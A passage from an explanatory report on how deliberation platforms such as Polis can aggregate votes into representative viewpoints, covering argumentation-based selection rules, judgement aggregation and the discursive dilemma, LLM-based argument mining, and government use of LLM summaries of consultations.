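| $\{p_1,p_2,p_3,s_1,s_2\}$ and $\{f_1,f_2,m_1\}$ | Egalitarian, harmonic | 0.9360 | 0.5 | 0.9697 | 154 |

The averages differ by 0.0018, which adds up to a third of one person's score across all 187 people. Three participants approved only $f_1$, and the first pair doesn't represent them at all. The second pair represents them fully and also raises the scores of five others who approved both $f_1$ and $f_2$. However, 12 people lose part of their score, mostly people who approved both $f_2$ and $p_1$. The slightly lower average seems worth accepting so that nobody is left out.

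The two pairs also give different impressions of the discussion. In *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the distance between two viewpoints by counting the arguments that belong to one but not the other. A larger distance suggests deeper disagreement. The viewpoints in the first pair are 5 apart and share $p_1$ and $p_2$, so an official would conclude that everyone wants proportional seats but that people differ on the details. Those in the second pair are 8 apart and share no arguments, which suggests a country split into two camps. Both descriptions fit the votes almost equally well, so a platform that publishes only one of them should at least report how many people each viewpoint fits.

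### What large groups can claim

Earlier sections applied justified representation to single comments. Applying it to viewpoints requires a new definition of a group that agrees. Bernreiter and colleagues define a group as sharing a viewpoint if that viewpoint fully represents every member. Strong justified representation requires that, whenever at least $n/k$ participants share a viewpoint, some published viewpoint fully represents all of them.

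Sometimes no choice of viewpoints can do this. Suppose there are four participants and three viewpoints, $\{a,c\}$, $\{a,d\}$ and $\{a,e\}$. Participant 1 approves $a$, participant 2 approves $a$ and $c$, participant 3 approves $a$ and $d$, and participant 4 approves $a$ and $e$. The platform may publish two viewpoints, so any two people who share one have a claim. Participant 1 shares a viewpoint with each of the others, so three groups have a claim: $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. Each group needs a different viewpoint, but the platform can publish only two. If it publishes $\{a,c\}$ and $\{a,d\}$, for instance, it leaves out the only viewpoint that fully represents participant 4, and the group $\{1,4\}$ has a valid complaint.

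Participant 1 causes the problem by counting towards all three groups. If every participant approved exactly one complete viewpoint, the groups could not overlap and the platform could always satisfy the requirement, but real participants rarely approve complete viewpoints.

Even where strong justified representation is possible, requiring it can be a bad idea. In the Canadian data, the viewpoint $\{p_1,p_2,p_3,s_1,s_2\}$ fully represents 135 people and $\{p_1,p_2,p_3,m_1\}$ fully represents 125. Both groups exceed the threshold of 93.5, so the platform must publish exactly these two viewpoints. They differ only on STV versus MMP, and only two of the 125 people approved $m_1$. The average score falls to 0.84, and the 11 people who approved only $f_2$ are not represented.

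The weaker requirement, which Bernreiter and colleagues call justified representation, is only that some published viewpoint fully represent at least one member of each such group. Maximum coverage and its greedy version always satisfy it. For maximum coverage, a swap argument like the earlier one for harmonic scoring shows why. If the published viewpoints fully represented nobody in such a group, the platform could raise the total by replacing one of those viewpoints with the group's.

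The other three rules can fail, and so can their greedy versions. In the paper's counterexample, there are two places and three viewpoints:

$$V_1=\{a,b,c,d\},\quad V_2=\{a,b,c,e,f,g,h\},\quad V_3=\{a,b,c,e,i,j,k\}.$$

Participants 1 and 2 each approve all of $V_1$, participant 3 approves $\{e,f,g,h\}$ and participant 4 approves $\{e,i,j,k\}$. The first two are half of the participants, so they have a claim to $V_1$. But publishing $V_2$ and $V_3$ gives the four participants scores of $3/4$, $3/4$, 1 and 1, while any pair that includes $V_1$ gives scores of 1, 1, 1 and $1/4$. The utilitarian, egalitarian and harmonic rules all rank $V_2$ and $V_3$ above any such pair.

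This counts less against those rules than it first appears to, because the two participants without full representation still have three of their four comments in a published viewpoint, while the alternative leaves someone with one in four. The requirement counts only scores of exactly 1, so it does not reflect this difference and is sensitive to mistakes. One wrong click can give a participant a conflicting pair, and under the ordinary score that participant can then never belong to a group with a claim. Defining the groups by core-representation avoids this problem, and the same results hold.

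### Computing the viewpoints

Each additional independent dispute doubles the number of viewpoints, so twenty disputes produce about a million. In the worst case, $m$ comments have around $3^{m/3}$ viewpoints, or about $4\times10^{15}$ for the 98 comments that remained in the Uber consultation.

Deciding whether $k$ viewpoints can fully represent everyone is NP-complete, even with one participant who approves one comment, because it is already hard to tell whether any viewpoint contains a given comment. The corresponding question for core-representation is harder still, even with only two participants. All four selection rules are NP-hard, and so are the greedy versions. The greedy versions are fast once the platform has a list of the viewpoints, which specialised software can often produce. The full utilitarian, egalitarian and harmonic rules have no efficient algorithm even with the list,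 unless P = NP.

Bernreiter and colleagues compared the full and greedy versions of the utilitarian rule, with a limit of 45 seconds, on artificial discussions with about 100 participants.

| Viewpoints to choose from | Full rule: solved, average time | Greedy rule: solved, average time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | 30 of 30, 0.03 s | 30 of 30, 0.01 s |
| 18–22 | 30 of 30, 5.63 s | 30 of 30, 0.03 s |
| 23–27 | 1 of 30, 17.24 s | 30 of 30, 0.06 s |
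| 28–32 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30, 0.12 s |

The greedy rule also chose 64 of 256 viewpoints in 22 seconds, but could not choose 128 of 512 within the time limit. Handling 256 viewpoints would be enough for a discussion with eight independent two-sided disputes, which is few for a national consultation.

### Simulated discussions

No collection of real discussions included both votes and attacks, so Bernreiter and colleagues generated 50 attack graphs with ten viewpoints each. In each graph they picked five viewpoints at random as the true positions of five camps, then created 20 ballots for each camp. A dispersion setting controlled how much the ballots differed from the camp's position, ranging from no difference to completely random ballots. Repeating this at 11 settings gave 2,750 simulated discussions.

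The tests mainly involved choosing three viewpoints. All four rules beat choosing viewpoints at random, although random choices also had a fairly high average score. The harmonic rule did almost as well as the egalitarian rule for the worst-off participant. Maximum coverage did badly for that participant, and its average score fell steeply as ballots became noisier. The utilitarian rule fully represented nearly as many people as maximum coverage did, even though it is not designed to. Publishing three or four viewpoints instead of five made the results only slightly worse, and publishing more than five improved them only slightly.

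The greedy versions lost little quality in most cases. At the worst dispersion setting, the greedy utilitarian and maximum coverage rules averaged 99% of the full rule's total, and the greedy harmonic rule averaged 97%. The greedy egalitarian rule reached only 89%, and 74% when choosing five viewpoints, probably because adding one viewpoint at a time often leaves the lowest score at zero until the end.

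For small discussions, Bernreiter and colleagues suggest publishing enough viewpoints to give everyone a core score of 1. For larger ones, they recommend maximum coverage if the organiser needs justified representation, and otherwise the utilitarian rule, with the harmonic rule as a fairer but less efficient compromise. The Canadian result supports the harmonic rule, which avoided leaving three people with nothing, with almost no loss of efficiency. The simulations cannot settle the choice because they generate ballots from consistent viewpoints plus noise, so they show how the rules perform only if people think that way.

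### Who decides what conflicts with what

Everything above depends on the attacks, and the Canadian ones are debatable. $f_2$ is the claim that first-past-the-post makes governance more stable, and $p_3$ is the claim that PR makes policies last longer. Someone could easily believe both, for example because single-party governments rarely collapse but often reverse their predecessors' laws. Someone could also think that STV is better on principle because it leaves parties out of the system ($s_1$), but that it would be easier to persuade the public to accept MMP ($m_1$).

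The votes support these doubts. Of the 40 people who approved $f_2$, 14 (35%) also approved $p_3$, not far below the 48% of all participants who did. Of the six who approved $m_1$, four also approved $s_1$. But only one of the 11 people who approved $f_1$ also approved $p_2$, which almost directly contradicts $f_1$. These numbers are small, and many people probably never saw the three comments about STV and MMP, whose numbering suggests that they were submitted late. Still, a platform could run the same check on every attack and review those where many participants approved both comments.

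Deleting the conflict between $f_2$ and $p_3$ changes the result more than the choice of rule did. Four viewpoints remain instead of eight, and the number of participants with a conflicting pair falls from 21 to 7. The pair of viewpoints $\{f_2,p_1,p_2,p_3,s_1,s_2\}$ and $\{f_1,f_2,p_3,m_1\}$ is then best, or tied for best, under all four rules, with an average score of 0.986 and a lowest score of 0.5, so there is no longer a trade-off between the average and the worst-off participant. Whoever decides which conflicts to include therefore has considerable power over the summary, and it is not obvious to readers that anyone has used it.

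Bernreiter and colleagues recognise that the moderator who adds the attacks must be fair. Even a fair moderator can make mistakes, as the paper does when it gives $\{f_1,p_2\}$ as an example of a set that is not conflict-free and later describes it as conflict-free.

A new attack can also override any number of votes. Suppose someone posts a late comment that attacks $p_1$, and no other comment attacks the new one. No viewpoint can now contain $p_1$, although 111 people approved it. The 33 people who approved only $p_1$ get an ordinary score of 0 with every viewpoint. Their core-representation score is 1, because no viewpoint contains anything they approve. An organiser who looked only at core scores would believe that the summary represented these people perfectly. Publishing both scores, along with a list of popular comments that no viewpoint contains, would be safer.

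Having participants propose the attacks can limit a moderator's power. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) includes such an attack in its hypothetical poll on night buses, from the argument that a longer route would use existing vehicles, and so add only marginal costs, to the objection that the subsidy competes with school repairs. The argument clearly counts against the objection but doesn't rule it out, since even a small subsidy uses money that could go to repairs. People asked to mark counterarguments will produce many attacks like this, and the definition of a viewpoint would treat them all as contradictions.

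Participants can also use links to promote their own side. In *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) simulated a poll where participants could link arguments to one another, and these links affected which arguments later participants saw. A coordinated group could flood the system and sharply reduce the range of reasons shown. Weighting links based on how many people had submitted them resisted this much better than treating all links equally. The simulation concerned recommendations rather than viewpoints, but a platform could similarly require several people, preferably from different opinion groups, to confirm an attack before it counts.

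### Finding attacks automatically

A large consultation has too many pairs of comments for a moderator to check. With 98 comments there are 4,753 pairs, and either comment in a pair can attack the other. Argument mining, which automatically extracts arguments and the relations between them from text, could in principle check these pairs. In 2024, Bernreiter and colleagues thought it was not yet ready to supply graphs of this kind.

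LLMs have made argument mining easier, but attacks are still hard to detect. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, had Gemini 2.5 models decide whether one part of a student essay supports another, attacks it or does neither. In their best system, two copies of a model argue over uncertain cases and a third decides. Its F1 score was 0.63 for support but only 0.427 for attacks. F1 combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of real relations that the system finds, and a perfect score is 1. If the two shares were equal for attacks, the system would have found 18 of the 42 real attacks in the test and reported 24 false ones.

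This test may overstate the problem for deliberation platforms. It contained so few attacks that a handful of answers could change the score substantially, and one author's essay contains fewer attacks than an argument between opponents. The models tested are also no longer current. But the test may also understate the problem, because the system only had to compare passages within the same paragraph, while a platform would have to compare every comment with every other.

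Results vary with the type of text. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) cites a score of 0.747 for a fine-grained version of the task on AbstRCT, a collection of medical trial abstracts, where the language is more regular. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) found that the main difficulty was locating the arguments in a text, and that the system performed substantially better when it was given them. This is encouraging for platforms like Polis, where each comment is already a separate short statement. But *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2, still treats how closely LLMs can match human judgements of how arguments relate as an open question.

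Debates are closer to online deliberation than essays or medical abstracts are. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) use an LLM to extract the arguments in a debate and the attacks and supports between them. Their method gives each attack a strength between 0 and 1 that takes the model's internal confidence into account. A platform could use these strengths to decide which proposed attacks a person should check first.

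Even if a system wrongly reported an attack for only 1% of the ordered pairs among 98 comments, it would add about 95 false attacks, and one unanswered attack is enough to remove a comment from every viewpoint. For now, it seems more sensible to have an LLM propose attacks and people confirm them.

Better models would not remove the difficulty entirely, because short comments leave a lot unsaid. In a 2025 workshop abstract (proceedings edited by David, Delobelle and colleagues), the computer scientist Anthony Hunter points out that people normally leave some of their premises or claims implicit and rely on shared knowledge to fill the gaps. Whether $f_2$ contradicts $p_3$ depends on what the commenters meant by stability, which neither the text nor the votes show.

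### Whether contradictions are mistakes

Some of the 21 conflicting ballots probably contain errors. But 14 of them involve the link between $f_2$ and $p_3$, and random errors would not obviously concentrate on one link. More plausibly, most of these people saw no contradiction.

An approval can also mean something weaker than the model assumes. A participant who clicks agree may only mean that a comment makes a good point, and most questions have good points on both sides. Three participants approved both $f_1$ and $p_1$. They may accept the principle that seats should match votes but fear that it would lead to deadlock in practice, which is a reasonable position for someone who is undecided. Sorting them into one camp hides that they are torn, which an official might want to know. The platform could show these participants the two comments and ask whether they meant to approve both.

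As in the election of single comments, counting only approvals ignores rejections. Suppose someone approves $p_1$ and rejects $p_2$ and $p_3$. Under Bernreiter and colleagues' score, $\{p_1,p_2,p_3,s_1,s_2\}$ is a perfect fit for this person, even though it contains two comments they voted against.

*Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation* (Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) records votes for, votes against and abstentions. One of its scores adds a point for each vote that matches the viewpoint and subtracts a point for each vote that clashes with it, counting comments outside the viewpoint as rejected. The viewpoint above now gets $1-2=-1$, while $\{f_2,p_1,p_2,m_1\}$ gets $2-1=1$ because it leaves out $p_3$. This is an improvement on platforms such as Polis, which already collect disagreements.

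Two parts of their approach are less convincing for online discussions. They require every ballot to be conflict-free, reasoning that participants know the attack graph, but this would disqualify 21 of the 187 Canadian ballots. They also compare the methods only for a single winning viewpoint, arguing that a set containing the highest-scoring viewpoint would score no higher than that viewpoint alone. But each participant is scored by the viewpoint in the set that best matches their own, so a second viewpoint can raise the average. In the Canadian data, the best single viewpoint averages 0.83 and the best pair averages 0.94.

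With a single winner, Rossie and colleagues' summed scores meet nine of the ten properties they test. The scores fail the requirement that a comment everyone approves must always win, which the researchers argue against because such a comment may be impossible to defend. They also consider letting votes weaken attacks, so that an attack counts only if the attacking comment has at least as much support as its target. That would stop an unpopular late comment from eliminating $p_1$, but it can produce a winning set whose members conflict in the original graph.

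### Measuring agreement between different conclusions

The methods so far give all participants the same attacks. In *Disagree and Commit*, Kampik and Nieves (2025) let people draw different conclusions from the same arguments and then measure how much they agree. Two positions are similar to the extent that they accept and reject the same items. The degree of minimum agreement is the highest satisfaction that a joint position can guarantee everyone. They also define corresponding degrees for the mean and the median.

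For example, three managers are choosing among initiatives $a$, $b$ and $c$. One wants all three, one wants $b$ and $c$, and one wants none. Adopting $b$ and $c$ matches their wishes on two, three and one of the initiatives, respectively, so the mean agreement is $2/3$. The minimum agreement is $1/3$, which is the highest possible because the first and third managers disagree on every initiative, so any decision matches one of them on at most one. A platform could report the mean and minimum next to its viewpoints to show whether a group disagrees with nearly everything despite a high average.

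Kampik and Nieves also attach a value to each argument and let participants rank the values. A person can then disregard an attack if they rank the value behind its target above the value behind the attacking argument. In one of their examples, three people consider four arguments and accept $\{a,d\}$, $\{b,d\}$ and $\{a,c,d\}$, with a minimum agreement of $1/2$. Removing the value behind $b$ raises the minimum agreement to $3/4$, which identifies that value as a source of the disagreement. In the Canadian discussion, one person could put fair shares of seats above the risk of deadlock and another could do the opposite, without the organiser calling either inconsistent. Participants would also have to state their values, which takes more effort than clicking "agree".

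New arguments can change how much people agree, even if nobody's values change. Kampik and Nieves show that minimum agreement can change only by a limited amount if participants keep their earlier conclusions unless a new argument gives them a specified kind of reason to reconsider. Preferred extensions do not always meet this condition. In one of their examples, adding a single self-contradictory argument that attacks two others leaves a person with no conclusions at all. On a platform where anyone can add a comment, the organiser would therefore need to recompute the viewpoints after each new attack and check any attack that removes a popular comment from them.

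## Aggregating judgements on statements that depend on one another

Two comments can depend on each other without conflicting, for example when one gives a reason for the other. If a platform counts the votes on such comments separately, the majority's answers can contradict one another even though each participant's answers are consistent.

Suppose three participants are judging whether their city should build a tram line. They all agree that it should if and only if the city has the money and the line would cut traffic.

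| Participant | The city has the money | The scheme would cut traffic | Build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both conditions for building but rejects building. In 1986, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit later named it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that takes a position on several connected questions. Judgement aggregation is the study of how to combine such answers.

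List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They asked for a rule that always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers, including everything that follows from them. No rule can do this and also meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of ballots, as long as each ballot is complete and consistent.
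- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which ballot.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all statements alike, so two statements with the same supporters get the same result.

The tram example proves this for three people. "The city has the money", "the scheme would cut traffic" and "don't build it" have two supporters each, so a rule that treats all people alike and all statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. The group contradicts itself if it accepts them, and if it rejects them it has to accept "build it" while denying both conditions for building.

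The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem with conditions that look milder. The result for each statement may depend only on the votes on that statement, and the group must adopt any answer that everyone gives. If the statements are connected tightly enough, only a dictatorship, in which one participant's ballot decides every result, meets these conditions. The encyclopedia illustrates the theorem with a court case that has the same structure as the tram example, but this seems to be a mistake. A group could follow the rule of accepting each of the three statements if everyone accepts it and rejecting it otherwise. Its answers would always be consistent and nobody would be a dictator, although any one participant could block the tram.

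### Ways out and their costs

A premise-based rule takes votes on the two conditions and derives the conclusion, so the city builds the tram line against the wishes of two of the three participants. The rule can even reach a conclusion that every participant rejects. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different two of these conditions are met and therefore opposes the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so the rule imposes the sacrifice.

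The rule also rewards dishonest voting. Participant 2 could stop the tram line by falsely answering that the city does not have the money. Someone also has to decide which statements are premises. This is harder on a platform where anyone can add a comment than in a court that follows a legal doctrine.

A conclusion-based rule counts only the votes on "build it", and the answer is no. The result follows the majority but gives the city no collective reasons for the decision, so an official could not tell whether a cheaper scheme would win support.

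More generally, a platform can decide the statements in a fixed order and let earlier results constrain later ones, so whoever sets the order chooses which majority to overrule. If the group first rejects "build it" and then accepts "the city has the money", it must deny that the scheme would cut traffic, although two of the three members think it would.

Distance-based rules need no order. They look for the consistent set of answers $J$ that is closest to all the ballots $J_1,\dots,J_n$ together:

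$$\min_{J\ \text{consistent}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(J,J_i),$$

where $d$ counts the statements on which two sets of answers differ. In the tram example, each of the three ballots has a total distance of 4, and rejecting all three statements has a distance of 5. The rule therefore ends in a three-way tie between the ballots that people cast. Larger groups will have fewer exact ties. If 40 people vote like participant 1, 31 like participant 2 and 29 like participant 3, accepting everything wins with a distance of 120, against 138 for the runner-up. The city then builds the tram line although 60 of 100 people oppose it.

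Slavkovik and Jamroga (2018), in *Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, name ties and heavy computation as the two main shortcomings of judgement aggregation rules. Even checking whether a given set of answers is among the winners is hard for many rules.

Discussion might remove the dilemma before anyone has to choose a rule. List and Pettit point to a case in which majority voting gives consistent answers. Suppose the participants can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. If their number is odd, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose answers are consistent. But discussion isn't guaranteed to produce such a line. Slavkovik and Jamroga model participants who move towards one another step by step, and the three in the tram example can't reach consensus by changing one answer at a time, because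 Participant 1 would contradict themselves with the first change.

### The same problem with attacking arguments

The dilemma also arises when people accept or reject arguments that attack one another. Suppose two objections, "the city can't afford it" and "it wouldn't cut traffic", attack "build it". Each objection has a reply, and the objection and its reply attack each other. A consistent participant accepts an argument if they reject everything that attacks it, and rejects it if they accept at least one attacker.

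Participant 1 rejects both objections and accepts "build it". The other two each accept a different objection and reject "build it". Each objection loses by two votes to one, and so does "build it", even though the group has rejected every objection to it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine such ballots, based on two principles. Under the plurality principle, the group adopts the most common answer for each argument, which can produce inconsistent results. Under the compatibility principle, the group never accepts an argument that any member rejects or rejects one that any member accepts, so it often stays undecided. This avoids inconsistent results, and supporters also argue that every member can defend the outcome in public.

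In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) tested which outcomes people prefer. They recruited 400 US residents online and gave each six short stories about a committee of ten. In one story, an expert advises the government to stock up on flu medicine. Journalists say the expert has a financial interest in the manufacturers, and the expert's employer denies it. Participants saw how the committee had voted on these two claims, then chose whether it should stock up or declare itself undecided.

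The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight groups, which differed in the committee's vote split (9–1 or 6–4) and in the text added to the stories. Participants saw either no added text, a repeat of the decision's consequences, a statement that every member would have to defend the decision, or a statement that all members would share the blame for a mistake. Three of each participant's six stories involved harm to an individual, such as a ban for a footballer.

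Participants chose the plurality outcome 64% of the time. They significantly preferred it in 11 of the 16 combinations of conditions and never significantly preferred the undecided outcome. They chose it 59% of the time when the decision would harm someone and 68% when it would not. Telling people that every member would have to defend the decision made no clear difference, which counts against the main argument for compatibility.

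Support for plurality was also lower when the minority was larger. The paper reports 58% support for 6–4 votes and 64% for 9–1 votes, but these numbers are inconsistent with an overall figure of 64%. Its statistical analysis implies a gap of about 12 percentage points, so support for 9–1 votes was probably around 70%.

The experiment did not present a discursive dilemma, so it does not show how people would resolve one. Within each story, the same majority rejected every objection and accepted every reply, so the majority's answers were consistent. The result is still useful to platforms because someone among thousands of participants will almost always disagree, and a strict compatibility rule would then leave nearly everything undecided.

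### Rating statements and the links between them

The methods so far treat the connections between statements as fixed, but participants may disagree about those too. *A model to support collective reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which participants add statements, propose links between them and then rate both. They rate how desirable a statement is on a scale from −1 to 1, and how far they accept the reasoning behind a link on a scale from 0 to 1. Links run from the proposal to its consequences, then to further consequences, and may not form a loop.

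The main example is a proposal for a sports centre. Residents link it to three consequences: richer residents, new businesses and damage to the neighbourhood's historical character. The first two together lead to less crime, which leads to higher house prices.

Each participant has a direct opinion of the sports centre, which is the rating they give it, and an indirect opinion, which their other ratings imply. If $v_i(s)$ is participant $i$'s rating of statement $s$, and $w_i(r)$ is their acceptance of a link $r$ from $s$ to a consequence $s_r$, the indirect opinion is

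$$e_i(s)=\frac{\sum_r w_i(r)\,v_i(s_r)}{\sum_r w_i(r)}.$$

If a statement has no consequences, or the participant rejects all its links completely, the direct rating takes the place of this average.

One resident rates the centre at 0.9. She is neutral about the neighbourhood's character, to which there are two links, and likes the other two consequences. Her indirect opinion is

$$\frac{0.2\times0+0.5\times0+0.1\times0.7+1\times1}{0.2+0.5+0.1+1}=0.59.$$

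Ganzer and colleagues call an opinion coherent if the direct and indirect values differ by less than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ for every statement. They do not require participants to be coherent, because people are often inconsistent and throwing out incoherent ballots would lose valuable information.

Another good reason not to require coherence is that sensible people can fail the test. The same resident rates less crime and higher house prices at opposite ends of the scale, while accepting that less crime leads to higher prices. Under the model, this is the greatest possible incoherence. But someone can easily want less crime for its own sake and regret its effect on house prices. The formula can't represent this because it derives a statement's value entirely from its listed consequences.

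Ganzer and colleagues offer five ways to compute the group's rating of a statement:

- Direct: average everyone's direct ratings.
- Indirect: average everyone's indirect opinions.
- Balanced: mix the two, with weight $\alpha$ on the direct average.
- Recursive: average the ratings only for statements at the end of a chain, then work back to the proposal, using the group's average acceptance of each link.
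- Mixed recursive: mix the direct average, with weight $\alpha$, and the recursive result.

All five accept any combination of ballots and treat participants equally. They differ in other properties, as follows.

| Property | Direct | Indirect | Balanced | Recursive | Mixed recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's opinion is always coherent | no | no | no | yes | if $\alpha<\varepsilon/2$ |
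| A statement that everyone rates at 1 gets a positive result | yes | no | if $\alpha>1/2$ | no | if $\alpha>1/2$ |
| A statement gets a positive result if everyone rates all its immediate consequences at 1 | no | yes | if $\alpha<1/2$ | no | no |
| Higher ratings for a statement never lower its result, if ratings of its links and immediate consequences stay the same | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

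The indirect and balanced methods have the third property only if each participant accepts at least one of the links to some degree, because the methods use only the direct rating of a participant who accepts none.

The tolerance is always below 1, so no value of $\alpha$ gives the mixed recursive method both of the first two properties. A method from this list that always produces a coherent opinion can therefore reject a proposal to which every participant gives the highest possible rating. This conflict is much the same as in the safety device example.

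If participants' own opinions are coherent and they all accept each link to the same degree, every method gives a coherent result. Ganzer and colleagues suggest using the direct average in that case. They expect real participants to be less coherent, so they recommend the recursive family, with $\alpha$ chosen to suit the debate.

The fully recursive version seems risky for a public platform. In the sports centre example, only the ratings of the neighbourhood's character and house prices affect the centre's result. Both average −0.33, so the centre also gets −0.33, whatever people think of the centre itself, new businesses or crime. The indirect method gives it a slightly positive rating of about 0.08 from the same ballots.

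A participant could also override the recursive result by adding a new consequence to the end of a chain. If someone claims that higher house prices lead to homelessness, the group's rating of homelessness replaces its rating of house prices, even if almost everyone rejects the link. The formula divides by the total acceptance, so a single link always gets all the weight. A platform could prevent this by ignoring links with low average acceptance.

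The results are easy to compute. Ganzer and colleagues tested the five methods on artificial debates with random ratings, 100 to 200 statements, and one to five million participants. The slowest, the recursive method, took less than 1.6 seconds on a desktop computer. Distance-based rules for yes-or-no judgements have no comparable guarantee of speed.

Collecting the ratings would be much harder. A debate with 200 statements and an average of 2.5 links from each would require about 700 ratings from every participant, more than 20 times the number of votes people cast in the median Polis consultation. The model also assumes that every participant rates every statement and link. A missing rating recorded as 0 would count as a neutral view of a statement but as complete rejection of a link.

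### Votes that change the strength of an argument

Social argumentation frameworks ask for less. *Equilibrium States in Numerical Argumentation Networks* (2014) describes the original version, which João Leite and João Martins proposed in 2011. Participants vote for or against each argument, and these votes set its initial support. Attacks from other arguments then reduce its strength. In the standard version, an argument $a$ with $v^+$ votes for it and $v^-$ against has the strength

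$$S(a)=\frac{v^+}{v^++v^-+\delta}\ \prod_{b\ \text{attacks}\ a}\bigl(1-S(b)\bigr),$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number.

Suppose "build it" has 60 votes for and 40 against, and the only argument attacking it is "the city can't afford it", which has 50 of each. If nothing attacks the objection, its strength is about 0.5, and it lowers the strength of "build it" from 0.6 to 0.3. The objection weakens the proposal without eliminating it, whereas a single unanswered attack removes an argument from every consistent viewpoint.

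A late attack has no effect until someone votes for it. But if $\delta$ is small, one vote in favour and none against gives it almost full strength. On a platform that counts authors as supporting their own comments, as Polis does, one person could then temporarily cancel a popular argument. The platform could avoid this by choosing a larger $\delta$ or waiting for a minimum number of votes.

The method may also count the same objection twice. Someone who thinks the city can't afford a tram line will probably vote for that objection and against "build it". The proposal then loses support once through the direct vote and again through the objection's attack on it. The relational model keeps direct and indirect opinions separate, so an organiser can decide how much weight to give each.

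The two approaches also differ in who interprets the links. In the original social framework, everyone shares the same attacks. In the relational model, a link becomes an attack or a support only when a participant rates it and the statement it leads to, so damage to the neighbourhood's character can count against the sports centre for one person and hardly matter to another. A contribution to *Proceedings of the Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016), motivated by online debate platforms, outlines a plan to study a social framework with votes on attacks as well as arguments, which would narrow this difference.

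### Whether separate votes are good enough

Judgement aggregation requires a lot of effort from participants. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, notes that most methods allow only complete and consistent ballots. A platform would have to identify which statements depend on one another, explain the connection, and get a yes or no from each person on every statement.

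It could instead let people vote on the connection itself, but that does not remove the dilemma. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) gives an example in which three ministers vote on whether current carbon dioxide emissions lead to global warming, whether the country should cut emissions if they do, and whether it should cut emissions. The votes have the same pattern as in the tram example, so the majority accepts the first two statements but rejects the third.

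Existing platforms do not collect the necessary information. Polis and Remesh do not ask how comments are connected. Barcelona, Madrid and Reykjavik have used platforms where people can give arguments for and against a proposal and vote, and Kialo structures debates. In 2020, Ganzer and colleagues said their model was more expressive than any existing participation system because it lets people rate both statements and the links between them on a continuous scale.

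Missing votes make the dilemma hard even to detect. If each participant votes on a random 5% of the comments, only about one in 8,000 will vote on all three statements about the tram line. In a consultation the size of Taiwan's on Uber, probably nobody would vote on all three, so the platform could not check any participant's answers for consistency.

This problem arguably does not matter for a report that gives only percentages, because the platform is reporting votes and not claiming that the group is a single rational person. In the tram example, 67% think that the city has the money, 67% think that the scheme would cut traffic, and 33% want to build it. A contradiction appears only when someone turns each percentage into a yes or a no.

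However, selecting a slate does something similar. Suppose 300 people vote, with 100 sharing the views of each of the three participants, and the platform must choose three comments from the three statements and their opposites. Approval voting picks "the city has the money", "the scheme would cut traffic" and "don't build it", with 200 approvals each. This slate also has the highest harmonic score, and everyone approves two of its three comments. An official who reads it would probably guess that people have some other objection to the tram line, when nobody does.

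Results like this are not always contradictory. In a real consultation, some people might oppose the tram line because of noise, and a platform that imposed the two-condition rule would misrepresent them. It is unclear how often true dilemmas occur in online consultations.

Most platforms should probably keep collecting separate votes and look for dependence only among the few comments that reach the final report. The organiser could then ask a random sample of participants about those comments together, including whether they accept the connection between them. Each person would cast a handful of extra votes, and the answers would show whether the people who accept the reasons are the same people who reject the conclusion.

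## Language-model summaries written without a vote

The methods described so far all start from votes or ratings. An LLM can instead summarize the comments alone within minutes. This avoids the problem of missing votes, and the model can identify comments that repeat or contradict each other. But it also leaves no votes for checking how well the result represents participants. Anyone with a complete vote matrix can check whether a slate satisfies justified representation, but it takes judgement to decide whether a summary represents a participant. In the simplest design, nobody asks participants whether the summary represents them.

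### How common the practice is

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), prepared with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, classifies 50 uses of AI from 22 countries. The largest category is "sense-making", which covers clustering, finding themes and summarising what citizens write. Bertelsmann Stiftung's policy brief of the same name (2026) lists 15 cases of sense-making, nine of virtual assistants and eight of translation.

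It is unknown how often governments rely on LLM summaries written without a vote. The 30% figure covers only cases that the researchers found through desk research, and the report's main chapter, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, warns that the findings do not generalise. The figure also includes other kinds of text analysis, such as the clustering of contributions to France's national debate of 2019, which drew 1.9 million online submissions.

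Governments have an incentive to use language-model summaries because they could save analysts' time. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months to analyse. Its AI incubator built a tool called Consult and tested it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The OECD reports that the tool identified themes well and sped up the analysts' work, but struggled to identify themes missing from its list. This is a serious weakness because an official who reads only the summary won't learn about the missing themes.

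### Sensemaker in Bowling Green

The large Kentucky consultation, centred on Bowling Green, combined Polis with an LLM. After the voting, Jigsaw's Sensemaker used Google's Gemini models to produce a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026).

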